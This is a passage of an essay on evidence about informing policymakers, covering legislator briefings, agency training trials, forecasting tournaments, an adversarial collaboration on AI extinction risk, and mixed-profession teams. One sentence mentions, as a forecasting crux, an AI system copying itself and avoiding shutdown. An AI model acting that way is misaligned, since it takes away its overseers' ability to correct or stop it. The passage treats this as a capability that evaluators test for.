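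Legislators may not all need to be briefed on AI, because some follow better-informed colleagues. Niskanen Center's *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* describes research on legislators who join a new committee partway through a term. Colleagues who usually cosponsor the same bills as the new committee member start voting with that member more often on the committee's subjects. Teaching a few respected members about AI could therefore influence many votes, for better or worse, depending on what they learn.

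Only one of these experiments was about AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Some emails contained a story, such as that of Robert Williams, an innocent man arrested after a faulty facial recognition match. Others gave neutral facts, and the rest only described the think tank. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* reports that facts raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. Emails about ethics and emails about competition between countries did equally well.

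The experiment counted clicking a link, or signing up for or attending a webinar, as engagement, so it measured attention and none of the four outcomes. Technical content gave an email no advantage, even on a technical subject, which is still useful for advocates to know. Legislatures with more staff and money responded more (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*), although those with less probably need the information more.

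Government agencies have been slower to change. The SPIRIT trial in Sydney gave six health policy agencies a year of workshops, leaders' forums, feedback and meetings with researchers. The agencies started in random order, two every six months, so the researchers could compare each agency with its own past and with those still waiting to start. Williamson, Barker and colleagues (2019) report in *Increasing the capacity of policy agencies to use research findings* that participants liked the program and 95% expected to use what they had learned. Their confidence in using research rose by 1.6 points on a scale from 7 to 35. Agencies also set up more systems to support research use.

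Overall, the staff did not report using research more. The only use that clearly rose was persuading other people, with the odds increasing about fivefold (plausible range 1.5 to 17). This is worrying for anyone who hopes that training turns officials into honest brokers, because practice at reading studies also makes issue advocates better at persuading. But the evidence is weak, because the survey relied on people's accounts of their own work and only 56% of eligible staff answered. Williamson and colleagues stress that 18 of 20 measures moved in the hoped-for direction, but this is less impressive than 18 separate successes because the same people supplied most of the answers.

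In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, every participant thought that creating and expanding independent research agencies would do the most to get evidence into health policy. This supports the case for reviving Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, but it is the opinion of people who would likely use such an agency and does not show that one improves laws.

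### Practice at forecasting

Accurate prediction is much easier to measure than good law. Starting in the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics for a living to put probabilities on thousands of events. In a 2005 book, Tetlock reported that they did poorly on average, and that their way of thinking mattered more for accuracy than their credentials. People who drew on many ideas and readily changed their minds, whom Tetlock called foxes, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who explained everything by one big idea. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialties. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to be foxes, so the study could not show whether hedgehogs would improve if they learned to think like foxes.

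An experiment later showed that some forecasting habits can be taught. In 2011, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies started a tournament in which five university groups competed to predict world events. Tetlock's group, the Good Judgment Project, recruited volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree and randomly assigned them to different conditions. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years, which covered 199 questions. Some volunteers took a 45-minute online course that taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Some worked alone, and others worked in online teams of up to 15 or 25.

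The organisers scored every forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

Score = 2 × (p − x)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the probability the forecaster gave and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who says 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it doesn't, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. The table shows average scores in the second year, for forecasts made in the middle of a question's life. The last column converts each score into the probability that a forecaster would have to give the right answer every time to earn it.

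| Second-year forecasters | Average score | Equivalent probability on the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.39 | 56% |
| Alone, trained | 0.36 | 58% |
| In a team, no training | 0.32 | 60% |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 | 63% |
| Superforecasters, in teams of their own | 0.19 | 69% |

*Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, 2023) reports that a training course made people 6% to 11% more accurate in each year of a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament, and that teams beat independent forecasters every year. Working in a team helped more than the course did, but the course required few resources for the improvement it produced.

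The superforecasters in the last row were the top 2% from the first year, whom the organisers put together in elite teams, an arrangement they called *tracking*. Because the superforecasters weren't assigned to these teams at random, their scores combine their talent with whatever they gained from working together. They also worked harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary teams. Measuring the effect of tracking would require leaving half of the best forecasters in ordinary teams. Luck doesn't explain their results, because their scores would then have slipped back towards the average in the second year, and they didn't.

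*Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, a re-analysis, estimates each person's underlying ability and controls for other influences on scores, including answering strategies. It finds that the effects of training and teams shrink, vanish or in some cases reverse. Participants could choose which questions to answer and how often to update, so a good score may partly reflect good tactics. Mellers and colleagues had already adjusted for when people forecast and how often they updated, and they still found the effects.

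This dispute matters little to an agency that wants accurate forecasts, because it gains whether its forecasters have developed better judgment or just check the news more often. It matters more to a legislator, who needs better judgment because they have to vote once, on a fixed date, and can't revise the vote as news comes in.

More than half of the improvement from training, teams and tracking came from less *noise*, or random scatter in people's estimates. A noisy forecaster might answer 20% on Monday and 40% on Thursday to the same question on the same evidence. The researchers had expected training to correct biases, which push a person's estimates in one direction. A committee can reduce noise without training by collecting its members' estimates separately and averaging them.

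*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) found that open-mindedness, cognitive ability and political knowledge all predicted accuracy among 743 participants in the tournament. So knowledge of the subject helps, and the course does not replace it. Tetlock had earlier found that open-minded forecasters, whom he called foxes, were more accurate.

The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average and mostly concerned wars, elections and economies. Rare events are a harder test. One question was whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. Good forecasters started at about 20% and went lower as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working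 alone. Events that deserve a 15% chance do sometimes happen, so this result isn't evidence against training. But there may never be enough AI disasters to tell a well-judged 15% forecast from a bad mistake.

### When opponents work together

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree work together to find out why and to agree on what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an eight-week collaboration held in April and May 2023. It concerned the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years) by 2100.

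The institute chose 22 people whose opinions were far apart. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The 11 concerned participants were specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. Both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
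|---|---|---|
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change was partly due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

This bears on Field's suggestion that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, against 31 for the typical concerned participant, and each side could summarise the other's case well. Their estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150. People who have never met the arguments may react differently, and nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, who tend to expect little change. Even so, a patient explanation may not persuade a sceptic.

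Participants then looked for *cruxes*, questions with an answer by 2030 that would do most to change their minds about 2100. The arithmetic limits how much a crux can do, because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each answer is. The institute gives the example of a concerned participant at 25% who thinks a crux has a 20% chance of turning out "yes". That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and "no" would raise it to 29.7%:

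0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that knowing the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Short-term economic effects and progress on many AI abilities, which much of the public argument is about, were not strong cruxes.

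The two sides differed more about how fast the world changes. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, while concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The two groups' estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were close, at 30% and 40%.

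These findings would help a lawmaker who has to listen to both sides. One sceptic said that a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, since both are far too high. If many sceptics think so, the two sides may be able to agree on a policy without agreeing on the probability.

Opponents in other fields have done a little better. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars who had tried this method said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. They had an advantage, because scientists who disagree about a theory can often design an experiment together and see the result within a few years. The AI group must wait until 2030 even for answers to its cruxes, and much longer for the main question.

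The project didn't measure any of the four outcomes, and it had no comparison group. It also dates from early 2023, so the same people might give very different estimates today. Its most useful product may be the list of cruxes, because in 2030 someone can check which side's short-term forecasts were better.

### Teams from different fields

Few experiments have directly tested whether teams from several professions make better decisions than teams from one. The nearest is PROSPER, a programme that brought together more than 400 local leaders from schools, police forces, parents' organisations and university outreach services to reduce drug use among young people. According to Issues in Science and Technology, over about five years these leaders became twice as likely as a comparison group to identify a programme that research had shown to work, and nearly three times as likely to understand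 how to run it. Later work found less drug use among young people, making PROSPER the only arrangement in this section with evidence that people's lives improved. But participants also got years of structured support, so the experiment can't show how much the mix of professions added.

Mixing people from different fields should help most when they know different things. If a virologist and an engineer both start at 50% on whether a model would help a novice, and each then sees separate evidence that justifies 70%, their joint answer should be about 84%. Averaging their answers gives only 70%, which ignores the second person's evidence. The organisers of the forecasting tournament corrected for this by moving the average of many independent forecasts towards 0% or 100%. Teams of superforecasters did not need the correction because they had already shared what they knew.

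Ordinary groups often fail to do this. Mellers and colleagues list the known problems: people leave the work to others, copy early opinions, and neglect information that only one member has. The last problem is worst for a mixed team, whose advantage is that its members know different things. In the tournament, however, teams whose members commented more were more accurate, and *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* found that cooperative teams and teams that reasoned explicitly in probabilities did better. But these teams were not formed to combine professions, and they answered fewer questions than people working alone, so they spent some of their time on coordination.

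In a 2005 study of 62 collaborations funded by the US National Science Foundation, Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler found that projects spread across more universities were less well coordinated and reported fewer good outcomes, while projects that spanned more disciplines did about as well as the others. If that holds for AI policy, separate employers, offices and routines are a bigger obstacle to coordination than separate fields. It would then make more sense for virologists and model testers to work for the same organisation, as they do at SecureBio, than to rely on a committee of distant experts that meets twice a year.

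A team drawn from several fields is probably worth the trouble only for questions that no single field can answer, which Ballantyne calls hybridised questions, and only if someone makes sure that each member shares what the others don't know.

### The evidence by arrangement

None of these experiments tested whether an agreement lasted or whether the people affected by a decision accepted it. The best evidence on agreements is historical and comes from the trial inspections at chemical plants and the seismologists' rehearsals for a test ban.

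| Skill or arrangement | Outcome tested | Strength of evidence | Tested on AI policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching researchers with legislators' offices | Use of evidence in bills, but not in enacted laws | Fair: one randomised trial, run by the programme's designers | No |
| Emailing research to legislators | Research language in social media posts | Fair: one large randomised trial with a tiny effect | No |
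| Emailing stories or facts to legislators | Attention only | Good: one large randomised trial | Yes |
| Neutral briefings on a bill | Support for the bill, whether good or bad | Fair: randomised trials | No |
| Training agency staff to use research | Use of evidence, by officials' own account | Weak: six agencies, with no general increase | No |
| Independent research agency for legislators | None; legislators say they want one | Weak: interviews | No |
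| Short course in probability | Accurate predictions | Good: randomised and repeated over four years, though one re-analysis disputes it | No; the questions were about world affairs |
| Forecasting in teams | Accurate predictions | Good, with the same dispute | No; the questions were about world affairs |
| Putting the best forecasters together | Accurate predictions | Fair: a large gain, but not randomised | Partly: superforecasters underestimated AI progress |
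| Adversarial collaboration | Change of opinion | Weak: 22 people and no comparison group | Yes, on AI risk |
| Teams of mixed professions | Knowledge of what works, and later drug use | Fair: one experiment, which also gave years of support | No |
| Trial inspections and joint rehearsals | Agreements that can be checked and that last | Fair: several historical cases, with nothing to compare them with | No |
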